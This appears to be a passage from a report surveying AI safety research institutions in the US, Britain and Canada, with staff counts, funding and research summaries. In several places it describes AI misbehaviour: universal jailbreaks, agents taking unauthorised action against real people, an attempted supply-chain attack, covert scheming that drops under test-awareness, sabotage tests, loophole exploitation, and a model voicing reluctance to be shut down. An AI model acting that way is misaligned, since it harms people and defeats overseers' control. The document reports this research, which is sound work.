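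Companies do better among highly cited papers. A third of Google's safety articles are highly cited, compared with about a fifth of those from Carnegie Mellon, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. Tsinghua has more highly cited articles than any other institution, but they average 163 citations each, compared with 366 for Carnegie Mellon's and 540 for Google's.

In the Emerging Technology Observatory's previous edition, which covered 2018 to 2023, Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford published the most. Tsinghua, in fifth place, was the only institution in the top ten from outside the United States. The top ten now includes three non-American institutions, though the Observatory's change of method may explain some of the difference.

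### Research groups outside the Bay Area

The universities look much smaller in a count of organisations. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists ten active groups at American universities outside the Bay Area, with 62 full-time equivalents (FTEs) between them.

| Place | Groups | Technical FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| Boston area | David Bau (Northeastern) 12, Dylan Hadfield-Menell (MIT) 10, Max Tegmark (MIT) 5, AI Safety Student Team (Harvard) 5 | 32 |
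| Madison, Wisconsin | Sharon Li (University of Wisconsin) | 10 |
| Pittsburgh | Vincent Conitzer (Carnegie Mellon) | 8 |
| New York | He He (New York University) | 4 |
| Amherst, Massachusetts | Scott Niekum (University of Massachusetts) | 4 |
| Washington | Shi Feng (George Washington University) | 3 |
| Louisville, Kentucky | Roman Yampolskiy (University of Louisville) | 1 |

That is about a tenth of the technical workforce on the list, but more than the 44 FTEs at Berkeley and Stanford. The Bay Area's lead in staff comes from its companies and nonprofits.

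Dylan Hadfield-Menell studied under Stuart Russell at Berkeley before he started the Algorithmic Alignment Group at MIT in 2021. The group studies how to specify what an AI system should do and how to check that the system does it. Some of its members helped compile *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a public database of 67 AI agents already in use. Developers described their agents' abilities in some detail, but only about a fifth disclosed a formal safety policy, and fewer than a tenth reported a safety evaluation by outsiders.

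Max Tegmark's group, also at MIT, has worked on interpretability and on how weaker AI systems can supervise stronger ones. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025) treats supervision as a game between an overseer and a stronger system, and rates both players with Elo scores, as in chess. When the stronger system was 400 points ahead, the overseer won about 52% of the time in a debate but less than 14% in each of the other three games, one of which was finding a flaw deliberately hidden in computer code.

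David Bau's group at Northeastern University in Boston is the largest of the ten and specialises in interpretability. It runs the National Deep Inference Fabric, a service that lets researchers without expensive hardware study the internals of large open models. In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025), members of the group and their collaborators gave a model short stories in which two characters each changed something, sometimes without the other seeing. They found that the model tags each character, object and state by its order in the story. When asked what a character believes, the model uses these tags to look back and retrieve the right state.

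Sharon Li's group in Madison studies how to tell when a model's output is unreliable. Its *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection* (2025) deals with false statements that a language model presents as fact. The method adds a learned vector to the model's internal activations, pushing true and false answers further apart so that they are easier to distinguish. It needs only a small set of labelled examples and leaves the model's parameters unchanged.

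At Carnegie Mellon, Conitzer's group uses game theory to study how AI systems should behave towards one another. Several of the university's other safety researchers specialise in attacks on models, and some of them founded Gray Swan, a Pittsburgh company that tests AI systems for weaknesses. Researchers from the university and the company worked on *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which reports on a public competition to make 22 AI agents break their rules. Contestants made 1.8 million attempts, and more than 60,000 succeeded.

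McAleese counts three people at Gray Swan and eight in Conitzer's group. Between 2019 and 2024, about 108 safety articles a year had a Carnegie Mellon author, far more than these two groups could have written.

New York University had two groups on the list until recently. Sam Bowman founded the NYU Alignment Research Group in 2022 and then joined Anthropic. According to the list, the group closed in 2024. He He's group is still active. She and her collaborators wrote *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025), about models that exploit a loophole in a task without mentioning it in their written reasoning. Their test cuts the reasoning short at different points and makes the model answer at once. A model using a loophole can usually get full marks very early, because it does not need the rest of the reasoning. The test caught more cheating than asking another language model to read the reasoning.

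### The government's testing centre

Washington matters to the field mainly because the federal government is there. In 2023 the Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency for measurement and technical standards. In June 2025 the institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, notes in its study of the centre's budget that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also gave it more work on national security and foreign AI that month. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), "super intelligence" being President Trump's preferred term for AI.

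According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's present duties include leading unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that could threaten national security, such as hacking or helping to make biological and chemical weapons. It also makes voluntary agreements with developers, helps to write voluntary standards, and checks foreign systems for backdoors and other hidden behaviour. It must also oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas: the adoption of AI at home, the adoption of American AI abroad, competition with China, secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries.

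The centre's tests are closer to safety research than this list suggests. Developers often give it versions of their models with some or all of the safeguards removed, so that its staff can test for abilities the safeguards would otherwise hide. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. The new agreements were with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic already had agreements dating from the Biden administration.

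The company Scale AI, in partnership with the centre, recently developed DualChem, a set of 600 questions about chemistry procedures that could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. Scale AI tested about 30 leading models on the questions. The models typically got half of the answers right, and the best got about two thirds. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the models answered most questions even when they had recognised the possible harmful use. They were also no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low.

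The centre is small for these duties. Congress gave it $10 million for fiscal year 2026, as it had in each of the previous two years. A $10 million loan from a government technology fund, spread over two years, brings its annual budget to about $15 million. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) puts its funding at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts it at slightly more than one-sixth, probably because Transformer includes the loan. Transformer also reports that the British institute has more than three times as many staff. McAleese counts ten full-time-equivalent staff at the American centre and classifies them all as governance, so his technical total excludes its testers.

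IFP estimates that the centre would need $84 million a year to do everything the Trump administration's AI Action Plan assigns to it, or $26 million to do a minimal version. The administration asked for $27 million for 2027. A House bill would provide $20 million, although its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the right figure is closer to $100 million. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, told Congress that people with the necessary skills could easily earn more in the private sector, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. But at the end of September 2026, at least two of the centre's teams, including the one that assesses frontier models, were not hiring.

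The centre has nevertheless attracted some well-known researchers from the Bay Area. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center in Berkeley, became its head of AI safety. In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became its director, but the White House removed him after four days. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has also been the centre's acting director since then.

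The centre has also lost much of its public role. According to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, administration officials told it in June 2026 to stop publishing its assessments of models while they put a new executive order into effect, though its internal testing continued. Later that month, Senator Budd's office (2026) released a letter to two of the responsible officials about the reported instruction. The ban does not seem to have been total, because NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that came out on 16 June. But in November ABC News still described the centre as having stopped publishing its research.

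In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's leaders had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear political appointees could change or suppress the centre's findings to suit the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring it more influence and money. It has little formal power to lose, since neither the companies nor other federal agencies have to act on its results.

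### Policy research in Washington

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is the main academic institution for AI safety in Washington. It opened in 2019 with a $55 million grant from Open Philanthropy. It studies how AI and other new technologies affect national security, and it runs the Emerging Technology Observatory. McAleese estimates that CSET has about 20 full-time equivalent staff working on AI safety and lists them under policy and governance.

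Whether Washington counts as a hub therefore depends on whether policy work is included. *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs*, a post on LessWrong, lists it with San Francisco, Berkeley, London and Oxford as one of the five cities where most of the field's talent is concentrated. But Shi Feng's group of three is the only Washington entry in McAleese's list of technical organisations. Most of the specialist organisations in Washington do policy research, because people come to the city to advise officials or work for them.

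### Why there are fewer nonprofits, and how far Boston differs

A professor who becomes interested in AI safety can work on it without founding an organization, because the university already pays a salary, admits students and provides an office, and publishing papers is part of the job. Someone who leaves a company to do the same research has to find donors, premises and colleagues, all of which are nearby in Berkeley. Many researchers elsewhere who want to work full time on safety outside a university still have to move. Academic groups also lose people to such moves, as NYU did when Bowman went to Anthropic.

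Shared offices are another difference. *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* says that a local community struggles to grow without an office, but there is little reason to open one until enough people would use it. It also notes that many North American cities have plenty of technical workers and no safety hub. Skilled workers are evidently not enough. Pittsburgh, for example, has the most productive university in the world by ETO's count but only one small company on McAleese's technical list.

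Boston comes closest to being an exception. It has 32 FTEs, more than twice the 15 in Zurich, Prague and Israel combined, and four groups within a few miles of each other. It also has the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, a nonprofit that runs research fellowships and is missing from McAleese's list. But all 32 FTEs are in university groups, and Boston has no independent research nonprofit comparable to METR or Redwood Research. The LessWrong post gives it only an honourable mention, alongside New York and Toronto, and one reader replied that a dedicated hub there was "long overdue".

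## London, Oxford and Cambridge

Britain has more AI safety staff than any country except the United States, at least in a count of organisations. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists about 143 full-time-equivalent technical staff there, nearly all of them in London, Oxford and Cambridge. Work began separately in each city. Oxford had an institute of philosophers, London had a company that wanted to build general AI, and Cambridge had a few academics concerned about human extinction. The British government started much later, in 2023, and is now the country's largest employer of safety researchers.

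### Oxford and the Future of Humanity Institute

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005. Three years earlier he had defined an existential risk as one that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* credits the institute with giving the world this concept. FHI studied AI alongside other threats to civilisation and the theory of decision-making under deep uncertainty. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the institute's work on AI to a large audience. In it he argued that a machine far more capable than people could have almost any goal, and that most goals would give it reasons to gather resources and resist being switched off.

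FHI was small, with about ten technical FTEs by McAleese's estimate, and influenced the field largely through the people who left it. Owain Evans went on to run a research group in Berkeley, and Jan Kulveit started one in Prague. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) began inside FHI in 2018 and later became independent. It has 40 FTEs on McAleese's policy list, second only to the European AI Office. Jade Leung worked at GovAI before she joined OpenAI and then the British government.

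The Future of Humanity Institute closed on 16 April 2024. It attributed the closure to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which housed it. From 2020 the faculty barred it from raising money or hiring, and in late 2023 decided not to renew the contracts of the remaining staff. Oxford gave no reasons. In a statement that appears in Daily Nous' *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute* (2024), the university called the closure a "difficult decision", thanked the researchers, and said that people elsewhere in the university would probably continue to work on the subject.

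The institute also accepted some of the blame in its final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), an oral history by Anders Sandberg, who worked there for most of its existence. According to The Decoder's *Nick Bostrom sparked a global AI debate*, the report concludes that FHI should have put more effort into university politics and its relationship with the faculty. *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down* quotes a passage that compares the institute to a colourful fish that grew too big for its hole.

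These accounts are compatible, but nearly all the detail comes from FHI, and the faculty's motives for the freeze remain unclear. The freeze came at a bad time because, by McAleese's count, the number of safety organisations began to rise quickly around 2020, just when FHI could no longer hire. A nonprofit in Berkeley could hire as soon as it found a donor, while FHI also needed its faculty's permission. Oxford still has policy researchers and academics who work on AI safety, but its only clear entry on the technical list is Aligned AI, a company with two full-time-equivalent staff, whose co-founder Stuart Armstrong came from FHI.

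### DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Hassabis and Legg had met at University College London, where both were studying how the brain works. The founders wanted to build artificial general intelligence, a system that could learn to do almost any intellectual task a person can.

Legg already thought such a system might be dangerous. He had discussed the risk in his 2008 doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence, and in 2011 he told readers of LessWrong that, of the risks facing the world this century, AI worried him most. DeepMind also had early links with the Bay Area. Hassabis and Legg spoke at MIRI's Singularity Summit in 2010, and DeepMind's first investors included Peter Thiel, who had given money to MIRI, and Jaan Tallinn, who later backed Anthropic.

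Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and agreed, as part of the deal, to set up an ethics board. DeepMind stayed in London and began to publish safety research, some of it with the other early centres. In 2016 Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Armstrong, then at FHI, studied how machines that learn from rewards respond to being interrupted. A robot that receives less reward whenever someone stops it may learn to avoid the person with the off switch. Orseau and Armstrong worked out conditions under which a learning system would neither avoid interruptions nor seek them, and found that one common learning method already met these conditions.

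The next year, researchers from DeepMind and OpenAI taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is easy to recognise but hard to define in code. People watched pairs of short clips and chose the one in each pair that looked more like a backflip. A program learned to predict their choices, and the robot practised whatever that program rated highly. The training took about 900 human judgments. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei worked on the project at OpenAI, and Legg and Jan Leike at DeepMind. Developers later used the same basic method to train chatbots.

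Google merged DeepMind with its American AI laboratory in 2023 to form Google DeepMind. One group at the company now works on alignment, including interpretability and scalable oversight, and another tests its models for dangerous abilities. McAleese puts its safety staff at 30 technical FTEs and ten in governance, but some of them work in the United States rather than London.

### Cambridge

The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Tallinn founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012. Like FHI, it studies AI alongside other possible catastrophes, including pandemics and extreme climate change. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence followed in 2016, with a £10 million grant from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity. Its philosophers, social scientists and computer scientists study how AI may affect society.

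Both centres are on McAleese's policy list, the Leverhulme Centre with 25 FTEs and the other with three. A researcher at the Leverhulme Centre commented that 25 was too high because much of its work is in ethics and the humanities, and perhaps a quarter concerns the governance of very advanced AI. The researcher also mentioned the centre's Kinds of Intelligence programme, which mainly develops tests for AI systems and advises policymakers on the results. The figure of 25 therefore overstates the centre's work on advanced AI, while the technical list omits its research on evaluation.

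Since David Krueger moved to Montreal, the only technical group on McAleese's list still in Cambridge is Geodesic, a nonprofit that started in 2025 and has four full-time-equivalent staff. Geodesic studies chain-of-thought monitoring, in which an overseer reads the reasoning a model writes before it answers and looks for signs of bad intentions. The method works only if the written reasoning reflects what the model is doing.

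### How the government became an employer

In 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Amodei of Anthropic and Hassabis at 10 Downing Street. Sunak recalls that they told him AI was advancing faster than even they had expected, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). His government set up a £100 million taskforce and appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to lead it. Hogarth had invested early in Anthropic and sold his shares to avoid a conflict of interest.

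In November the government held the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The United States and China joined the summit's declaration on the risks of advanced AI, which Chatham House's *Trump, Stargate, DeepSeek* (2025) calls a "rare advantage" for Britain in AI safety. Sunak announced at the summit that the taskforce would become a permanent body, the AI Safety Institute.

The AI Security Institute drew its first senior researchers from nearby institutions. The institute says that by February 2024 it had recruited leaders from DeepMind and Oxford and hired 23 researchers. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, at DeepMind and Oxford. Leung became chief technology officer that spring. In an article by the think tank CEPA, Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the institute, attributes its success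 to early political support, freedom to operate, money and good recruits.

On 14 February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI). Peter Kyle, the minister responsible, told the UK Parliament that the new name better described what the staff had always done, which was to work on serious risks with security implications, not on freedom of speech or deciding what counts as bias. In a later letter, DSIT, the technology department that then housed the institute, described the institute's work with defence scientists and the National Cyber Security Centre, and mentioned the possibility that AI might one day cause harm without anyone directing it. The institute has continued to study alignment and AI control under its new name.

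### Staff, pay and budget

The AI Security Institute reports more than 100 technical staff, not counting policy and operations, and funding of £66 million per financial year. It had just over 30 technical staff in May 2024. The New York Times puts its total staff at roughly 100, which is hard to reconcile with the institute's figure. McAleese counted 50 full-time-equivalent technical staff there in 2025. Replacing his 50 with 100 would raise Britain's total from 143 to 193 and its share of the world's technical workforce from 24% to about 30%. This calculation leaves out growth elsewhere since his count.

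Apart from senior leaders, AISI staff can earn up to £145,000 a year. That is high for the British civil service but far below what AI companies offer. The New York Times reports that many staff turned down packages worth millions of dollars. Xander Davies, an American who studied at Harvard, chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco. He leads the team that attacks models to find ways round their safeguards. The institute can also offer access to unreleased models and priority use of public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion.

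AISI's funding has grown under governments of both main parties. The 2025 Spending Review allocated it £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. That would last just over three and a half years at £66 million a year. In autumn 2026 the government announced another £120 million for testing, research and technical standards. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) does not say over how many years the institute will receive it.

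AISI has been less stable as an organisation. In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up DSIT, and the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. Lionel Tarassenko told the House of Lords that such a reorganisation takes 12 months, or about three generations of frontier models, according to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*. Hogarth, now AISI's chair, warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random, as Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reports.

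The leadership has also changed. Adam Beaumont, former chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, replaced the founding director in 2025. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* saw his appointment as confirming the institute's focus on national security. By November 2026 Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell were its directors. Leung had stepped down as chief technology officer at the end of September for personal reasons and become vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

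The institute's closeness to the prime minister gives it unusual influence for a research body. In late November its directors wrote to Burnham about the growing use of AI to build new AI systems. They said that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", and that no reliable evidence shows these techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that Burnham cited the letter before a parliamentary committee on 30 November. He wants an international agreement on AI when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* adds that the institute will publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting.

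### What the institute tests

AISI has evaluated more than 30 frontier models, many of them before release. Developers give it access under voluntary agreements. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, the institute found more than a dozen weaknesses that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them all, according to CEPA. In April 2026, AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and it published its findings on the model's hacking abilities within a week.

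The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, summarises two years of such tests. Between two generations of models, the time AISI's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak (a general method of getting a model to ignore its safety rules) rose about 40-fold, from minutes to several hours. But the testers still found a way round the safeguards of every system, according to DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. In February 2026 the institute described an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks even against the best-defended systems. A few months later Davies's team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot.

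In 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained and unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a routine test of hacking abilities. It later examined why one of the models, Claude Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that others rely on). The institute has since changed the security of its testing systems.

AISI has no power to stop a company from releasing a model or order it to change one. The institute says that working closely with companies gives it "privileged access to their development approaches", but The New York Times reports that the institute's researchers receive no information about how the leading models are trained and built. AISI shares some of its findings only with certain companies and government agencies. Inspect, its software for running evaluations, is free for anyone to use.

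### The San Francisco office

The government announced in May 2024 that the institute would open an office in San Francisco, its first abroad. The government wanted to hire from the Bay Area's pool of technical workers, deal directly with AI companies based there and in London, and strengthen its relationship with the United States, according to the announcement carried in SystemTek's *UK Government’s trailblazing Institute for AI Safety to open doors* (2024). A research director was to lead a first team of technical staff. Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* reports that the institute, then only about six months old, announced the office together with its first public test results.

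The first reason suggests that London could not supply all the people the institute wanted, even with DeepMind and several leading universities nearby. Some candidates in Berkeley or San Francisco would work for the British government but would not leave California. AISI also depends on the companies' goodwill for access, and OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters in San Francisco.

### Grants and the Safeguarded AI programme

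AISI also pays for research elsewhere. An early scheme offered up to £200,000 per project for work on how society can cope with AI failures, and made 20 awards in April 2025. AISI also funds the larger Alignment Project, together with governments, companies and charities. By February 2026, the project's total funding had reached £27 million and the funders had chosen a first group of 60 projects. If all the money went to that group, the average grant would be £450,000, enough to pay a few researchers for a year or two. The grants allow academics in places without a safety nonprofit to work on alignment without moving.

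The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds speculative research, runs a programme called Safeguarded AI. It began in 2024 with £59 million under David Dalrymple, a mathematician and programmer who had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). Dalrymple wanted a mathematical argument that an AI system will stay within stated limits, which is closer to how engineers certify a bridge or an aircraft than to most safety research, which tests finished models for failures.

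In this method, experts first build a mathematical model of the part of the world in which the AI will act, such as an electricity grid. They then write a precise specification of what must not happen, such as a blackout or an overloaded power line. An AI system proposes a plan, along with a proof that the plan meets the specification in the model. A separate and much simpler program checks the proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it.

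The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the model and the specification. A grid follows known physical laws and has failures that engineers can define, but it would be much harder to specify every way a general-purpose assistant might harm someone. The approach is therefore most promising for narrow tasks with high stakes. ARIA pays outside teams, including an Israeli research group, to do the work, and has only one FTE on McAleese's list. The government gave the whole agency at least £1 billion in the 2025 Spending Review, according to Pinsent Masons.

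### Independent groups in London

Apollo Research is the largest independent technical group in Britain, with 19 full-time-equivalent staff on the 2025 list. Marius Hobbhahn and several colleagues founded it in London in 2023 to study scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers do not share. It tests models for AI companies, and in November 2026 OpenAI named Apollo as one of its embedded assessors.

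In September 2025 Apollo and OpenAI published an attempt to train this behaviour out of a model. They looked for covert actions, such as hiding information or secretly breaking a rule. They taught OpenAI's o3 model to read and reason about written principles against such actions before acting. Across 26 tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, the trained model mentioned more often in its reasoning that it might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness made it behave better. Part of the improvement may therefore disappear when a model believes it is not being tested. AISI also studies whether models can tell that they are in a test.

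Connor Leahy and two colleagues founded Conjecture in London in 2022 after working with EleutherAI, an online group that built freely available language models. The company has the equivalent of ten full-time staff. Its main research plan was to build AI from parts that reason in steps people can follow, so that users would know what the AI could and could not do. Andrea Miotti, who had worked at Conjecture, later founded ControlAI, a London campaign group that wants governments to restrict the development of superintelligent AI.

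Many of the smaller groups meet at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a shared office that opened in 2023. Like Constellation in Berkeley, it brings together small organisations, independent researchers and training programmes. MATS has used it for participants who continue their projects after the main programme, and ARENA, a course in the engineering skills needed for safety research, takes place there. McAleese lists ten FTEs for LISA and its related programmes, compared with 18 for Constellation.

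### American firms and British ones

OpenAI chose London for its first office outside the United States in 2023. In early 2026 it announced that the city would have its largest research and engineering centre abroad, whose work will include safety. According to the law firm CMS's *London calling* (2026), OpenAI's main stated reasons were Britain's concentration of talent and habit of working across disciplines. Anthropic also came to London in 2023 and expanded its office there in 2026.

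These expansions support a common complaint that Britain hosts American AI companies instead of building its own. The Indian Express article *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* describes the country as "not home to any major AI developers". DeepMind is based in London, but Google has owned it since 2014.

The government has tried to change this with its £500 million Sovereign AI Fund. The fund has backed companies including Ineffable Intelligence, a new model developer whose founder came from DeepMind. It has also backed Isomorphic Labs, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, as The Straits Times' *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet* points out. The sums are small by the industry's standards. Mike Dixon, a member of the House of Lords, estimated that the leading companies would spend about £500 billion on AI in 2026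 and that Britain's public spending would be about £1.5 billion, or roughly 0.3% of that. *Budget Bytes* (2026), from the British technology trade association techUK, also calls the fund's money modest by global standards.

Britain does produce AI companies. ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, and Wayve, which develops self-driving technology, are based in London, and British technology start-ups raised more than $14.5 billion in venture capital in the first part of 2026. But none of these companies trains general-purpose models that compete with the best from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so the complaint is largely correct about frontier labs.

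It is less true of safety research. The table below divides the British entries on McAleese's list by who runs them.

| Run by | Entries | Technical FTEs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| British government | AISI 50, ARIA 1 | 51 | 36% |
| British nonprofits and companies | Apollo 19, Conjecture 10, LISA 10, Geodesic 4, Aligned AI 2, Formation Research 2 | 47 | 33% |
| American company | Google DeepMind 30 | 30 | 21% |
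| University | David Krueger's group 15 | 15 | 10% |

The list counts all 55 of OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety staff as American, so its British total leaves out those who work in London. Even if all of them worked there, American companies would employ only about 43% of the British total. The list probably undercounts the companies, but it also uses an old figure for AISI, and updating it would raise the government's share to about half.

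Most of these researchers work for British institutions but depend on American companies for the systems they study. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model, Mythos 5.1, from AISI. The institute confirmed that nobody outside the United States had access to it. According to other reports, the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them. The British government replied that AISI was still working with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*.

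In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, though he did not name them all. He was confident that access would continue, but added that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

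## Canada: Montreal, Toronto and Edmonton

Canada was a leading centre of AI research long before it had any specialist safety organisations. Researchers in Toronto, Montreal and Edmonton developed several of the methods behind today's AI systems, using public money when few other funders were interested. Two of them, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, began to warn of catastrophic risks in 2023. The federal government set up a safety institute in 2024, and in 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that is trying to build a safer kind of AI.

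### How public money kept neural networks alive

A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, and it learns by adjusting the strength of the connections. For much of the 1990s and early 2000s, most AI researchers thought the approach had little future. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which governments and private donors fund, was more patient. It began in 1982, and its first programme was on AI and robotics. In 1987 it helped bring Hinton from Carnegie Mellon University to the University of Toronto. Hinton was also glad to leave the United States, where the military paid for much AI research.

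In 2004 CIFAR started a programme on neural computation, led by Hinton. Bengio, at the Université de Montréal, and Yann LeCun, at New York University, were members. The programme paid for regular meetings, which gave a small, scattered group a reason to continue. In 2012 Hinton and two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a neural network in an annual image-recognition contest. Its five best guesses did not include the right label for about 15% of the pictures, compared with 26% for the next-best team. Google bought the three researchers' start-up the following year.

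Researchers in Edmonton specialised in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. Alberta's government began funding a machine learning centre there in 2002, and Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the field's standard textbook, joined the University of Alberta in 2003.

The 2017 federal budget gave C$125 million to a Pan-Canadian AI Strategy led by CIFAR, which describes Canada as the first country to have such a strategy. The strategy supported three institutes: Mila in Montreal, which Bengio had founded; the Vector Institute in Toronto; and Amii in Edmonton, the successor to the Alberta centre. It also paid for research chairs to attract professors to Canada and keep them there. The 2021 budget added as much as C$443.8 million over ten years. These programmes were mainly meant to train researchers and help businesses use their work, and had little to do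 with the risks of very advanced AI.

### Two scientists change their minds

For years Bengio played down colleagues' warnings that AI could become dangerous. In an open letter to researchers he had trained or influenced, Bengio (2026) attributed this to motivated reasoning. He could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm, and told himself that any catastrophic risks were remote and that others would deal with them in time.

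Yoshua Bengio changed his mind about the risks of AI after trying ChatGPT in early 2023. *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) describes his alarm at how well it handled language and how fast such systems were improving. That March he was the lead signatory of an open letter that asked AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May so that he could speak freely about the dangers. He had thought that machines more intelligent than people were at least 30 to 50 years away, but he no longer did. Both men then signed a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to the risks of pandemics and nuclear war.

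The warnings carried unusual weight because Hinton and Bengio had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with LeCun. Bengio later became the first researcher to pass a million citations on Google Scholar, according to HotNews.ro's *Cel mai citat cercetător din lume*. After the Bletchley Park summit he led the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by experts from many countries.

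Other pioneers of the field were not persuaded. LeCun does not think that today's systems pose catastrophic risks. Sutton has argued that people should prepare for AI to succeed them and should not fear it.

### University research in Toronto and Montreal

A few professors in Toronto had turned to safety by the time of these warnings, and some of their best-known work was with Anthropic. In 2023 Roger Grosse of the University of Toronto and colleagues at Anthropic published a way of tracing a language model's answers to its training data. The method estimates how an answer would change if a given passage had appeared one more time in the data. In one test, the researchers traced an answer in which a model said it did not want to be shut down. The most influential passages for a small model merely shared words with the question, while those for a model with 52 billion parameters tended to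 be about survival or about machines with human emotions. This is some evidence for the worry that systems can pick up human drives by imitating human writing.

David Duvenaud, also at the University of Toronto, led a team at Anthropic while on leave. In 2024 he, Grosse and others published tests of whether a model could sabotage the people relying on it. These included steering someone towards a bad business decision and inserting errors into code unnoticed. The models of the time showed some ability to do both, but simple precautions were enough to contain them.

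David Krueger strengthened safety research in Montreal when he returned from Cambridge in 2024 to a post at the Université de Montréal and Mila. He had taken his doctorate in Bengio's department before going to Britain in 2021. At Cambridge he helped run a well-known experiment on how a system can learn the wrong goal. A program learned to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the program usually ignored it and ran to the right-hand end anyway. It was as skilful as before, but it had learned to reach the end of the level instead of the coin.

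Many Canadian-trained researchers have gone to American companies, but there is no reliable count of them. Sutskever went to Google and then helped to found OpenAI. Gillian Hadfield, an economist and lawyer who works on alignment, is on leave from Toronto and has a post at Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore. Canada loses some of its best-known people, though Krueger moved to Canada. Bengio's letter asks employees of frontier companies who put safety first to leave.

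### The Canadian AI Safety Institute

The federal government launched the Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI) on 12 November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. The American testing centre had the same initials until its name changed in 2026. Law360's *Canada launches new Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* describes two streams of research, one that the government directs and one in which CIFAR funds projects that researchers propose. CIFAR received C$27 million for its stream, according to *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026).

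The awards so far are small, as the table shows.

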